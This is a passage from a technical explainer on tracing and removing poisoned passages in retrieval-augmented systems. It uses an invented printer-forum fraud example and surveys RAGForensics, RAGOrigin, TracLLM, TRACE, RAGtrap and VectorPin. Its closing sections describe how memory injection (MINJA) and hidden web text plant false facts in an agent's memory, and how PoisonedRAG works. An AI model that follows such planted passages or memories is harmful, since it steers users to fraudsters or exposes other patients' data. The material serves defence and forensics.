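The prompt instructs the judge model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the passage is true. Without this instruction, a model with safety training might react to the falsehood instead of judging the link between the passage and the answer.

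The toy printer example illustrates the loop with *k* = 3. Its passages were A (the correct instruction, similarity score 0.96), D (the fraudster's number, 0.94), B (a harmless remark about passwords, 0.80) and C (invoices, 0.35). Suppose the forum contains two more posts with the fraudster's number, E (0.90) and F (0.75).

| Round | Retrieved | Judged guilty | Harmless so far |
|---|---|---|---|
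| 1 | A, D, E | D, E | A |
| 2 | A, B, F | F | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C | none | A, B, C |

F did not cause the customer's answer, because it was not in the prompt. But if the company had removed only D and E, F would have moved into the top three, and the next customer might have received the same number. The judge can be wrong about a passage, so the investigator should also run the question again to check that the answer has changed. If the database records who supplied D, E and F, the investigator can look up what else those suppliers contributed.

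Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO against three attacks, namely both versions of PoisonedRAG and one that plants instructions. For each combination of dataset and attack, they collected 50 wrong answers that matched the attacker's target. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6% of the passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. At that 2.7% rate, a search that examines five harmless passages would flag one of them in about one of every seven cases.

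One of the simpler methods in the comparison prompted the answering model to explain which passages it had used. This method missed 17 to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, but against planted instructions it did slightly better than RAGForensics on two of the three collections.

The team also tested RAGForensics against attackers who had full knowledge of it. In one test, each poisoned text included a statement that it would lead the model to the correct answer. In another, the attacker inserted the correct answer into the poisoned text. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged no more than 4.3% of the harmless ones.

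These results depend on having a target answer to compare the passages with. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RAGForensics can't trace an attack that makes the system give random wrong answers.

### Scoring passages by probability

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) developed RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?*, partly because RAGForensics fails when the link between a passage and the answer is disguised. RAGOrigin measures probabilities instead of relying on a judge's verdict. Several people worked on both systems.

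To narrow the search, RAGOrigin first ranks the collection by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into groups of *k* passages and has the model answer from each group in turn. It stops when the proportion of tested groups that reproduce the wrong answer drops to half. In the toy example, the first group (A, D and E) produces the fraudster's number, and so does the second (B, F and C) if the model follows F. If the next two groups are unrelated and don't produce it, the proportion is two out of four, so RAGOrigin stops with 12 candidate passages.

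Each candidate *u* gets three scores:

- The retrieval score is the similarity between the vectors of the question and the passage. The paper's abstract calls this retrieval ranking, but the formula uses the similarity itself.
- The relevance score measures how probable a small language model finds the question's wording after reading the passage.
- The influence score measures how probable the same model finds the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

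For a wrong answer *r* with |*r*| tokens, the influence score is:

$$\mathrm{GC}(u)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log P(r_j\mid u,\,q,\,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

The relevance score has the same form but uses the question's tokens instead of the answer's. RAGOrigin standardizes each of the three scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averages them. It uses K-means clustering to split the candidates into two groups by this average and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

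RAGOrigin's clustering only works if the candidates include both poisoned and harmless passages. A variant that used the top five passages instead of the adaptive search missed almost half of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions, probably because most or all of the five were poisoned and the clustering put some of them in the "harmless" group. If every candidate is harmless, the clustering still produces a higher-scoring group. RAGOrigin assumes that an attack caused the wrong answer, so an investigator has to check that separately.

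In the main tests, Zhang, Xin and colleagues used five question-answering collections and nine attacks, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. RAGOrigin condemned at most 3% of the harmless candidates and missed less than 1% of the poisoned ones. Five of the attacks aimed at a false answer, and RAGForensics did almost as well on these. The other four made the system refuse to answer, like the blocker documents described earlier. On Natural Questions, the results for RAGForensics were:

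| Attack | Poisoned texts that RAGForensics missed | Attack success after removal of the texts it found |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% |

Removing the texts that RAGOrigin flagged cut all five success rates to zero. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think instructions inside these texts misled RAGForensics' judge. The judge's task may also be unclear when the reported answer is a refusal, because a passage can cause a refusal without stating anything that agrees with it.

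Tracing one wrong answer took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors. Using GPT-4o-mini to check whether answers matched cost at most $0.0004, excluding hardware. The small scoring model can have as few as 0.5 billion parameters with little loss of accuracy.

RAGOrigin also worked when users worded the question differently from the attacker, missing at most 2% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions. The team then tried to evade it by adding a harmless passage, a poisoned text for another question, or characters chosen to lower the scores. Against these attempts, also on Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless candidates. These results are strong, but they come from the system's developers and from cases in which the attack had definitely succeeded.

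### Passages that share the blame

A leave-one-out test, which removes a passage and checks whether the answer changes, fails if an attacker has planted five texts that each suffice to produce the wrong answer. Removing any one of them changes nothing because the other four remain, so the test identifies none of the five. Under the definition above, the five texts together form the minimal set, and each of them is responsible.

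Testing each passage alone solves this problem but misses passages that cause a wrong answer only in combination. Suppose one forum post says that customers can reset the password by phoning the regional service desk, and another lists the fraudster's number as that desk's. Neither post alone leads the assistant to recommend this number for password resets, so both pass the single-passage test. Removing either post stops the wrong answer, so each forms a minimal set by itself. An investigator who stops after finding one would leave the other in the index, where it could combine with a later post.

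Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to deal with both cases. They call their task context traceback: finding the passages in a prompt that contributed most to a given output. To calculate the Shapley value, imagine adding the passages to the prompt in random order and recording how much each one raises the probability of the wrong answer when it arrives. A passage's value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For *n* passages *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T<sub>n</sub>*, the formula is:

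$$\phi(T_i)=\sum_{S\subseteq T\setminus\{T_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{T_i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *T* is the set of all *n* passages, *S* is the set already in the prompt when *T<sub>i</sub>* arrives, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the wrong answer given *S*. If this probability is always either 0 or 1, the three tests give these scores:

| Passage | Alone | Leave one out | Shapley value |
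|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five texts that suffice alone | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Each of two texts that work only together | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A text with no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five redundant texts, only the first one added makes a difference. Each text comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a fifth of the credit. With two texts that need each other, the one added second gets the credit. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half.

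Calculating Shapley values for many passages takes too long, so TracLLM calculates them for groups. To find the five most important passages out of 200, TracLLM divides the 200 into eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores and cuts each in half. It repeats this until each remaining group contains one passage, which takes five or six rounds. To make the scores more accurate, TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%, because a passage that affects the answer only in combination with another contributes nothing when it is added first. It can also improve accuracy by using several scoring methods and taking each passage's highest score.

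Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds all the responsible texts when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, or when the answer needs all of them. The proof assumes that the Shapley values are exact and that the investigator asks for at least as many passages as there are responsible texts. Real cases can fall between these two conditions. For example, planted texts might outweigh the correct passages only if at least three planted texts are present.

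In their tests with PoisonedRAG, the system retrieved 50 passages per question, and the attacker had planted five texts. Llama 3.1 8B gave the answers. The table shows what share of the passages named by each method were planted:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 19–33 |
| Each passage alone | 87% | 77% | 75% | about 2 |
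| Estimated Shapley values | 82% | 75% | 71% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 96–144 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected with redundant texts. Testing each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and 48 to 80 times faster. In this attack a single planted text can usually produce the wrong answer, so the tests barely measure TracLLM's advantage with texts that work only together. An investigator can therefore start by testing each passage alone and use TracLLM if that finds nothing.

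The results were similar for instructions hidden in long documents, where 94 to 98% of the passages that TracLLM flagged were malicious. TracLLM took about six to eleven minutes per case, compared with four to five seconds for testing each passage alone. When the model cited its own sources for these documents, only 21 to 25% of the citations pointed to malicious passages. Wang and colleagues note that a planted instruction can mislead the model about what to cite.

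TracLLM always names as many passages as the investigator requests. If the attacker planted one text and the investigator asks for five, at least four of the named passages will be harmless. RAGOrigin avoids this problem by using clustering to determine how many passages to name. But it scores influence one passage at a time, so it could underrate texts that work only in combination. It missed at most 2% of the poisoned texts in a test of what the paper calls a multihop attack.

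Despite the weakness of leave-one-out tests, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published in July 2026, use one as a live filter. RAGuard also trains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower. The filter generates an answer from all the retrieved passages, and then another answer with each passage left out. Passage *i* gets an anomaly score:

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\max(0,\,\Delta H_i)$$

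The similarity *s<sub>i</sub>* compares the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H<sub>i</sub>* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The weight λ was 0.5 in the tests. RAGuard discards the passage with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest. With five passages, the model must generate six answers instead of one, although an operator with a local model can generate the five extra answers together.

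Kumar and colleagues tested the filter on a small version of Natural Questions, with at most one poisoned passage among the five retrieved for each question. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, attacks succeeded for 10.1% of the questions without a defence, 7.2% with the specially trained retriever alone, and none with the filter. However, the attacks were weak even without a defence, and each test was a single run with only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. The poisoned texts were rewritten versions of correct passages, and the team did not test PoisonedRAG's texts.

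The paper describes redundant texts as the filter's main known weakness. It proposes removing the highest-scoring passage and repeating the test, but reports no results for this. Repeating the test may not help much against five redundant texts, because removing one leaves four, and the next leave-one-out test still shows no change. The test shows an effect only when a single planted text remains.

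### Words that recur across passages

Planted texts that support the same false answer tend to repeat it, which can also help an investigator. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes TRACE, a system that uses this repetition by looking for words that strongly influence the model and occur in several of the retrieved passages.

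TRACE measures influence with gradients. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for one token in a passage and *y* is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:", then the influence of the token is:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big\rVert_2$$

A high value means that a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the probability that the model continues with *y*. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in several passages. It then replaces *y* with each of these phrases and recalculates the influences. If the same influential words still recur in enough passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

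TRACE flags the retrieved set as suspicious and gives a likely target answer. It does not identify the poisoned passages, but an investigator could search the index for the target answer, which in the printer example might be the fraudster's phone number. Unlike RAGForensics, TRACE doesn't need anyone to report a wrong answer first. However, it needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used with models that a company can reach only through a provider's interface.

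Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG on the usual three collections, with five planted texts per question. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks on average, exposed the attacker's answer in 81% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless retrievals. More sensitive settings raised detection above 90% for nearly every model, and stricter ones cut false alarms to just under 8%, but no single setting did both. The team recommends TRACE only for first-stage screening, because false alarms will outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare.

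TRACE took about 1 second per question with two of the models and 9 seconds with a third. RAGForensics, using the same models as judges, took 5 to 9 seconds with the first two and 17 seconds with the third. TRACE detected 95 to 100% of the attacks, and RAGForensics detected 85 to 99%. The comparison used TRACE's sensitive settings and did not report false alarms, so it is weak evidence of which system an investigator should trust. Attacks with a single planted text are outside TRACE's scope because nothing recurs.

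### True passages that look guilty

Passages that agree with each other are often correct. Chen and colleagues built 17 retrieved sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. On these sets, TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of runs across three models, three times its usual rate. The sample is small, but the problem follows from the method, which can't distinguish true recurring answers from false ones.

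A true passage can also contain the wrong answer. Suppose an assistant answers "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI, and one of the retrieved passages correctly describes Tim Cook as the head of Apple. That passage makes "Tim Cook" a more probable answer, so RAGOrigin may give it a high influence score, and RAGForensics' judge may flag it too. The low average false-positive rates don't show how often this happens, because most harmless passages in the tests probably didn't mention the wrong answer.

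On the printer forum, such a passage could be a warning: "Someone is telling customers to phone this number to reset their password. Don't call it." Deleting this post because it contains the fraudster's number would remove information that protects customers. A simple check is to give the assistant only the warning and the original question. If it tells the customer not to call, the warning did not cause the bad answer by itself. But if the splitter separated "Don't call it" from the rest, the chunk may have caused the bad answer, and the fix is to correct the chunking.

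Leave-one-out tests have a similar problem with unusual passages. Kumar and colleagues note that their filter may remove a harmless passage that contains a unique fact, because the answer changes so much without it. When 30% of the samples were poisoned, the correct passage was among the top five for 32% of questions without the filter and 27% with it. On the invented forum, this problem would mainly affect posts about faults that no other source covers.

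Two accurate passages can together cause a false answer. If one gives the reset procedure for an old printer and the other gives the procedure for a new model, the assistant may combine steps from both. A counterfactual test would correctly identify both passages as causes, although neither contains an error. The passages need clearer labels that include the model numbers.

A false passage can cause a bad answer without being an attack, as with the satire discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. TracLLM traced the suggestion to a joke comment on Reddit. Neither TracLLM nor RAGForensics is designed to distinguish such a joke from an attack.

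### Errors from the model's memory

Some wrong answers don't come from the retrieved passages. The model may have learned a false or outdated fact in training and repeated it despite correct passages in the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call a user's report of such an error non-poisoned feedback. To recognise it, they run RAGForensics, remove the passages it identifies as poisoned and submit the question again. If the system still gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it.

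That conclusion is safe only if RAGForensics found all the poison. In tests of refusal attacks on Natural Questions, the system still gave the attacker's answer to 68 to 93% of the questions after RAGForensics had removed everything it found. An investigator following the rule would have blamed the model in most of these cases, even though poisoned texts were still in the index. If the answer doesn't change, the investigator should therefore search again with another method, such as RAGOrigin.

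Another test is to ask the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, what it learned in training could explain the error. This doesn't prove that the passages are harmless, since an attacker may have planted a falsehood that the model had already learned. If the model gives the right answer or "I don't know", the passages probably contributed. The model is unlikely to produce the fraudster's exact phone number without the passages unless that number appeared in its training data.

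Deleting passages can't correct an error that comes from the model's memory, so the operator has to add something. Zhang, Liu and colleagues insert a correct text along with a second text that helps it rank among the top *k* for the question. They report that this made the answers more accurate on all three collections. PoisonedRAG's texts similarly combine an answer with something that gets it retrieved, so the company should record its own additions, or a later investigator may mistake them for poison.

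## What counts as one source, and how to remove all it supplied

After tracing a bad answer to a passage, an investigator still has to find what else the same party put into the index. The company may define that party as a website, a forum user or a person with several user names, and this choice determines how much it deletes. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz use the term "source identity" for the stable name of the party that supplied a chunk, as distinct from the address where the text was found. Revoking a source means deleting every chunk recorded under its identity and refusing later content from it.

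### What each definition removes

Suppose someone has now read the suspect posts from the invented printer forum. All 25 chunks from the suspect account were poisoned, the two flagged chunks from other users were harmless, and the account's owner had no other account. The table shows what the company would delete under different definitions of the source. The figures for the page, the threads and the crawler are newly invented.

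| What the company deletes | Chunks deleted | Harmless ones among them | Poisoned chunks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged chunks | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Address: the page behind one complaint | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Documents: every thread in which the account posted | 90 | 65 | 0 |
| Account | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Author: every account of the same person | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain: the whole forum | 400 | 375 | 0 |
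| Connector: everything the web crawler loaded | 30,000 | 29,975 | 0 |

A connector, such as a web crawler or a link to the ticket system, is a program that loads content from one kind of place. A false purge is a harmless chunk deleted along with poisoned ones, and the false-purge rate is the share of deleted chunks that were harmless. The rate is 94% for deleting the whole forum and 72% for deleting the threads. The rate alone is a poor guide, because deleting just the flagged chunks lowers it to 22% but leaves 18 poisoned chunks in the index.

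What counts as one source depends on who is responsible and when they had control. It is the whole domain if the site owner is hostile, and the connector if someone tampered with the loader itself. If an attacker stole an honest user's account in June, the company should delete what the account posted from June onwards and keep the rest.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) advises operators to choose the narrowest unit of deletion that the evidence supports. In its test, deleting by source, by import batch or by individual item removed every poisoned item. Deleting by source also removed about 83% of the clean content, and deleting by batch removed about 43%. Deleting by item removed no clean content, but it requires the operator to already know every poisoned item, which the printer company did not when it had only nine hits.

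The company can revoke an account only if the loader saved the account's identifier in a separate field. Ask Astro kept the author's name inside the text, and Trail of Bits found that this made the name easy to forge. A user could post a comment laid out like a complete discussion, with invented names for the participants, and the database would store it as part of one long text. A reader looking for statements from the vendor's staff would have found forged ones. The developers have since fixed the fault.

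### How RAGtrap records and revokes

Kapelinski and Kreutz built RAGtrap as a gate between the document loader and the vector database. For every chunk, the gate stores a provenance record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Chunk identifier | The document and the chunk's position in it |
| Address | Where the loader found the text |
| Source identity | The party that supplied it |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the chunk's exact bytes |
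| Detector verdicts | What the sanitizers reported |
| Time | When the chunk entered the collection |
| Signer | The key that signed the record |
| Signature | A cryptographic signature over all the other fields |

The hash function, SHA-256, gives a different fingerprint if even one byte of the text changes. The operator signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether someone has altered it since.

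RAGtrap also keeps two indexes. If chunk *i* has the text *c<sub>i</sub>* and the source identity *s<sub>i</sub>*, the content-hash index *H* and the source index *S* contain:

$$H(h)=\{i:\mathrm{SHA256}(c_i)=h\},\qquad S(s)=\{i:s_i=s\}$$

The traceback procedure uses *H* to find out who supplied a suspect text:

1. Calculate the hash of the suspect text.
2. Look up every record with that hash.
3. Stop without an answer if there is no such record, or if the records name different sources.
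4. Check the signature and return the source identity.

The revoke procedure uses *S* to remove everything from that source:

1. Read the source's list of chunk identifiers.
2. Delete each chunk and its entries in both indexes.
3. Mark the source as revoked, so that the gate refuses its later content.

In the printer example, an investigator can use the hash of a fraudulent post to find the account, and then find the account's 25 chunks. This works only if the loader entered the account as the source identity. The paper's sample record has a web domain in that field. If the loader entered the forum's domain there, the same procedure would delete all 400 chunks.

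RAGtrap has no detector of its own. Its prototype stores the sanitizers' verdicts but still admits the chunks they flag. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend that a working system quarantine those chunks. They compared RAGtrap with eight related tools and defences and found none that describes removing a source's stored content. A later paper by Xu, Zhou and colleagues does include revocation by source.

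The records need little storage or signing time. Each is 575 bytes and takes about 56 microseconds to sign, so the records for the invented company's 200,000 chunks take up 115 megabytes and about 11 seconds of signing time.

### What the tests of RAGtrap show

To compare revocation with deleting whole documents, Kapelinski and Kreutz put poisoned passages from the PoisonedRAG attack into 206 documents made of Wikipedia text. The documents contained 672 harmless chunks in total. Deleting every document with poison in it had these results:

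| Poisoned chunks per document | Chunks deleted | Harmless ones among them | False-purge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 672 | 77% |
| 2 | 1,084 | 672 | 62% |
| 3 | 1,290 | 672 | 52% |
| 5 | 1,702 | 672 | 39% |

With three poisoned chunks per document, revoking the attacker's identity removed all 618 injected chunks and no harmless ones. The datasets did not record who had supplied each passage, so Kapelinski and Kreutz gave all the poisoned passages one attacker identity and the clean passages other identities, which made this result certain in advance. The test confirms that the software deletes what its index lists, but it does not measure how often a real source supplies only poisoned passages.

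The figures for deleting whole documents also depend on the set-up. Every document contained poison, so this method always deleted the entire collection. The documents were short, with about three harmless chunks each. Deleting a long manual with one poisoned chunk would produce a far higher false-purge rate.

A second test used 1,000 passages retrieved for 100 questions, half of them poisoned. Kapelinski and Kreutz looked up each passage in RAGtrap and also ran RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, the tracing methods described in the previous section:

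| Method | Time per passage | Model requests | Poisoned passages found | Precision | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGtrap lookup | 78.7 microseconds | 0 | – | – | – |
| RAGForensics | 1.7 seconds | 1,000 | 96% | 88% | 13% |
| RAGOrigin | 64.5 milliseconds | 2,000 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

The first row has no accuracy figures because RAGtrap only reports a passage's recorded supplier and does not judge whether the passage is poisoned. RAGForensics flagged 13% of the harmless passages, compared with at most 2.7% in its developers' main tests. One likely reason is that the judge was a small open model with 3 billion parameters instead of GPT-4o-mini.

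The lookup was about 21,000 times faster than RAGForensics and 819 times faster than RAGOrigin, but an investigator with nine suspect chunks would wait only 15 seconds for RAGForensics. The lookup's more useful advantage is that the record includes the supplier's name, which neither tracing method provides. An operator without provenance records has only the tracing methods.

Deletion was also fast. In a collection of 4.4 million chunks, RAGtrap found and deleted 100 chunks in 43 microseconds, while a search through the whole collection took 208 milliseconds. Both times come from an in-memory prototype, so they leave out the effects of disks, networks and caches. Even 208 milliseconds hardly matters in an investigation that takes hours.

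The third result concerns suspect texts that differ from the stored ones. An investigator may have copied the text from an answer log, for example, where a formatting step had changed it. Kapelinski and Kreutz reworded a random share of the 500 poisoned texts and looked them up again. RAGtrap traced 99% of the texts when none had changed, 69% when the target share was 30%, and 50% when it was half. The figures follow almost directly from the design, because a reworded text has a different hash and the lookup cannot find it. If *p* is the share of changed texts:

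$$\text{recall}\approx 0.99\,(1-p)$$

The missing 1% were five texts that also appeared under a harmless identity. An investigator can avoid this loss entirely by logging the identifiers of retrieved chunks and using them to read the chunks back from the store. Each chunk's record shows its supplier, so the investigator doesn't need to search by text.

This is early evidence. Kapelinski and Kreutz presented the paper at an undergraduate research workshop at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian cybersecurity symposium. The tracing test used one set of questions and one attack, and nobody has yet reported testing RAGtrap on a production database.

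### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true or that the named account's owner wrote it. If an attacker posts from a stolen account, the gate correctly signs a record with the victim's name. The signature also stays valid if someone attaches the record to a different chunk, so the operator also has to recalculate the hash of the text.

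VectorPin, a second design for signed records, also covers the vector. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, developed it to stop insiders from smuggling data out of a company inside slightly altered embeddings. For each embedding, VectorPin signs a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. A later check can give several results:

| Result | Possible explanation |
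|---|---|
| The vector does not match | Someone altered the vector after signing |
| The text does not match | The text changed, or a new parser extracted it differently |
| The key is unknown or the signature invalid | Someone forged the record |
| The model does not match | The vector came from a different embedding model |

If a vector fails the check, Wanger recommends removing it from retrieval, raising an alarm and importing the text again from the original. He surveyed seven vector databases and libraries and found none with this kind of check built in.

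VectorPin would help against the attack on Qdrant described earlier, in which someone wrote vectors directly into the database. The planted vectors would have no valid signature, so a system that rejects unsigned chunks would exclude them. RAGtrap's hash covers only the text, so it would not reveal that someone had moved a chunk's vector closer to popular questions while leaving its text intact. VectorPin has no standard field for the supplier, but an operator who wants both protections could put the source identity in its optional signed fields.

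Neither design would stop the fraudulent post about printer passwords. The crawler downloads the post as written, the embedding model converts it correctly, and the gate signs the result. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin protects a text only from the moment of signing. An attacker with the private key can also sign anything.

Agent memories have the same problem. According to *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), a signature on a memory shows that an authorised component wrote it, and a hijacked plugin is still an authorised component. Xu, Zhou and colleagues cite a similar result for a defence called RAGShield. Checking provenance alone gave no protection against an insider with valid signing credentials.

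### Pages that change after collection

The page at a chunk's address may no longer contain the text that the crawler collected. Trail of Bits describes an attacker who posts a whole discussion from several fake accounts just before an import and deletes it just afterwards. The assistant keeps using the discussion, though the forum's moderators never see it. The auditors rated this weakness high severity for Ask Astro.

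A company may also approve a harmless page and later import a poisoned version of it. Sometimes an attacker can replace the page by buying its domain after it expires. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite work by Carlini and colleagues on two public image datasets, which listed web addresses on domains that had since expired. Registering some of those domains for $60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of each dataset.

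An investigator should examine the stored chunk and treat the live page as separate evidence. A difference between the two does not prove an attack, since an honest user may have corrected a mistake. The company also needs the old versions to establish when a text changed. RAGtrap creates new records when a document changes and retires the old ones, but it relies on the surrounding system to keep old versions of the document.

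Trail of Bits recommends that deletions on the original site reach the database promptly. This would limit the attack that uses a short-lived discussion, but it would also remove the evidence, so a company that does this should keep the provenance record and a copy of the chunk outside the index. The auditors also warn against relying on forum moderators, whose aims may differ from the company's, to keep the index accurate, and recommend that people review the stored content regularly.

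### The same text from two sources

Suppose the printer's manufacturer publishes a safety notice and a forum user copies it word for word. The two chunks have the same hash but different suppliers, so RAGtrap's traceback gives no answer. An attacker could exploit this by posting the same false text from two accounts. Chunk identifiers solve the problem here too, because they show which copy the system retrieved.

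RAGtrap's revoke procedure deletes only the revoked source's copy. This is the right result for the safety notice, which remains available from the manufacturer, but it also leaves the second copy of a false text in place. After revoking a source for poisoning, the company should look up the hash of each poisoned chunk and read any copies stored under other source names.

Some systems store identical texts only once. If the record names only the first supplier, revoking that supplier removes the text even if other suppliers also provided it. The record should list every supplier, and the system should keep the text as long as one of them is still trusted, unless the text is false.

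### One attacker with many accounts

Revoking by account relies on the attacker having few accounts. If the 25 poisoned chunks had come from 25 accounts with one post each, the seven real hits would have exposed seven accounts. Revoking those would have left the other 18 chunks in the index, just as deleting only the flagged chunks would have.

To find the rest, the investigator needs a link between the accounts, such as the same phone number in their posts, registration within the same hour or a habit of answering each other. The forum's owner may also have their email and network addresses. Innocent accounts can show any of these signs. For example, colleagues in one office share a network address, and a post that warns customers about the fraudster also contains the fraudster's number.

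The company should keep the account as the basic identity and store any link between accounts separately, with the evidence for it. If the link turns out to be wrong, the company can then restore the honest accounts without undoing the rest of the revocation. It can't do this if the loader has replaced all the account names with one "author".

### Copies that outlive the source

By the time the company revokes an account, other users may have quoted its posts, and the assistant may have used them in summaries, cached answers and its own notes. These copies have different identifiers and often different suppliers, so the source index doesn't list them.

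Exact hashes don't find quoted posts, because a single added word changes the hash. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest methods for finding near-duplicates as future work. One of these, MinHash, estimates the Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words or short phrases *A* and *B* in two texts:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a post and a reply that quotes it contain 15 different words in total and share 12 of them, their similarity is 12/15 = 0.8. The company could search for everything above 0.7, for example, but a person would have to read the results because a reply that quotes the false advice to correct it would also score highly.

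The company needs only the log of retrieved chunks to find and delete every cached answer whose prompt contained a revoked chunk. RAGtrap supplies the chunk identifiers for this but leaves clearing the cache to the surrounding application.

Summaries are harder. Suppose the assistant writes a weekly digest of printer faults from 12 forum posts, one of which came from the revoked account. The digest may repeat the false advice in new words, and its recorded author is the assistant. To find it, the system must have stored which texts went into it. If an arrow leads from each text to everything made from it, the material to delete is the revoked set *R* plus everything that can be reached from it:

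$$\mathrm{Del}(R)=R\cup\{x:\text{a path leads from some } r\in R \text{ to } x\}$$

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines correct deletion this way for the memory of language models, and stores the arrows in what it calls a provenance graph. The graph has to exist before the incident. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that systems that summarize their memories without recording the sources have already lost the information needed for deletion.

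*Forget the Lineage* (2026) shows how to record which texts each memory came from in mem0, an open-source memory program for AI agents, with about 140 lines of code. The code records as a new memory's parents the incoming message, every older memory retrieved while the model was writing, and any recent messages the model was shown. This catches every way a text could have influenced the new memory. But revoking a text also deletes memories the model wrote with that text in view, even if it didn't use the text, so a false purge is likely. The paper limits the damage by letting the model read only a few messages at a time and by writing new summaries from the material that remains. In the printer example, the company would delete the digest and have the assistant rewrite it from the other 11 posts.

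The same paper found that mem0 keeps a second database with the raw messages and the history of each memory. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that history. An operator who checks only the vector database would miss that copy.

Deleting a text and everything derived from it can still leave its content recoverable. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) hid 456 invented secrets in long conversations, then deleted the messages that stated them and everything derived from those messages. A model given the surviving related records could still work out 85 to 99% of the secrets. When the same model first chose ten more messages to delete, it could still work out 39 to 76%.

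The study is about private facts, which ordinary records support independently, as when an appointment or a booking gives away a diagnosis. No such records support a fraudster's phone number, so a simple falsehood should be easier to remove. The study is more relevant when an attacker plants several texts that each contain part of a false claim, as with the two posts about the regional service desk.

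### Poison in an agent's memory

Poison can also enter through an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a company as the official emergency booking service, and the assistant stores this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company. Blocking the page at that point would not help, because the claim is already in the assistant's memory.

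The best-known attack of this kind is MINJA. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* on agents that work with hospital records, shop online and answer exam questions. These agents store past requests with the reasoning that followed, and use them as examples for similar requests. The attacker is an ordinary user who might want requests about patient A to return patient B's data.

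The attacker sends normal requests about patient A with a remark that connects A to B. The agent repeats the connection in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker shortens the remark with each new request. Eventually, the memory contains requests that look ordinary but have the false connection in their reasoning. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these examples and follows them.

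On average, the agent produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and 76.8% of victims' later test requests led to the attacker's result. The second figure ranged from 57% for one set of hospital records to 98.9% for online shopping. For that set of hospital records, the success rate fell from 69% with 25 unrelated requests from other users to 31% with 100. It stayed above 80% for the other hospital records and the shopping agent.

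Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, doubt that the attack works as well in practice. They started with six correct memories, two of which concerned the targeted patient:

| Memory at the start | Memories retrieved per request | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct memories | 3 | 7% | 0% |
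| Six correct memories | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct memories | 10 | 38% | 27% |

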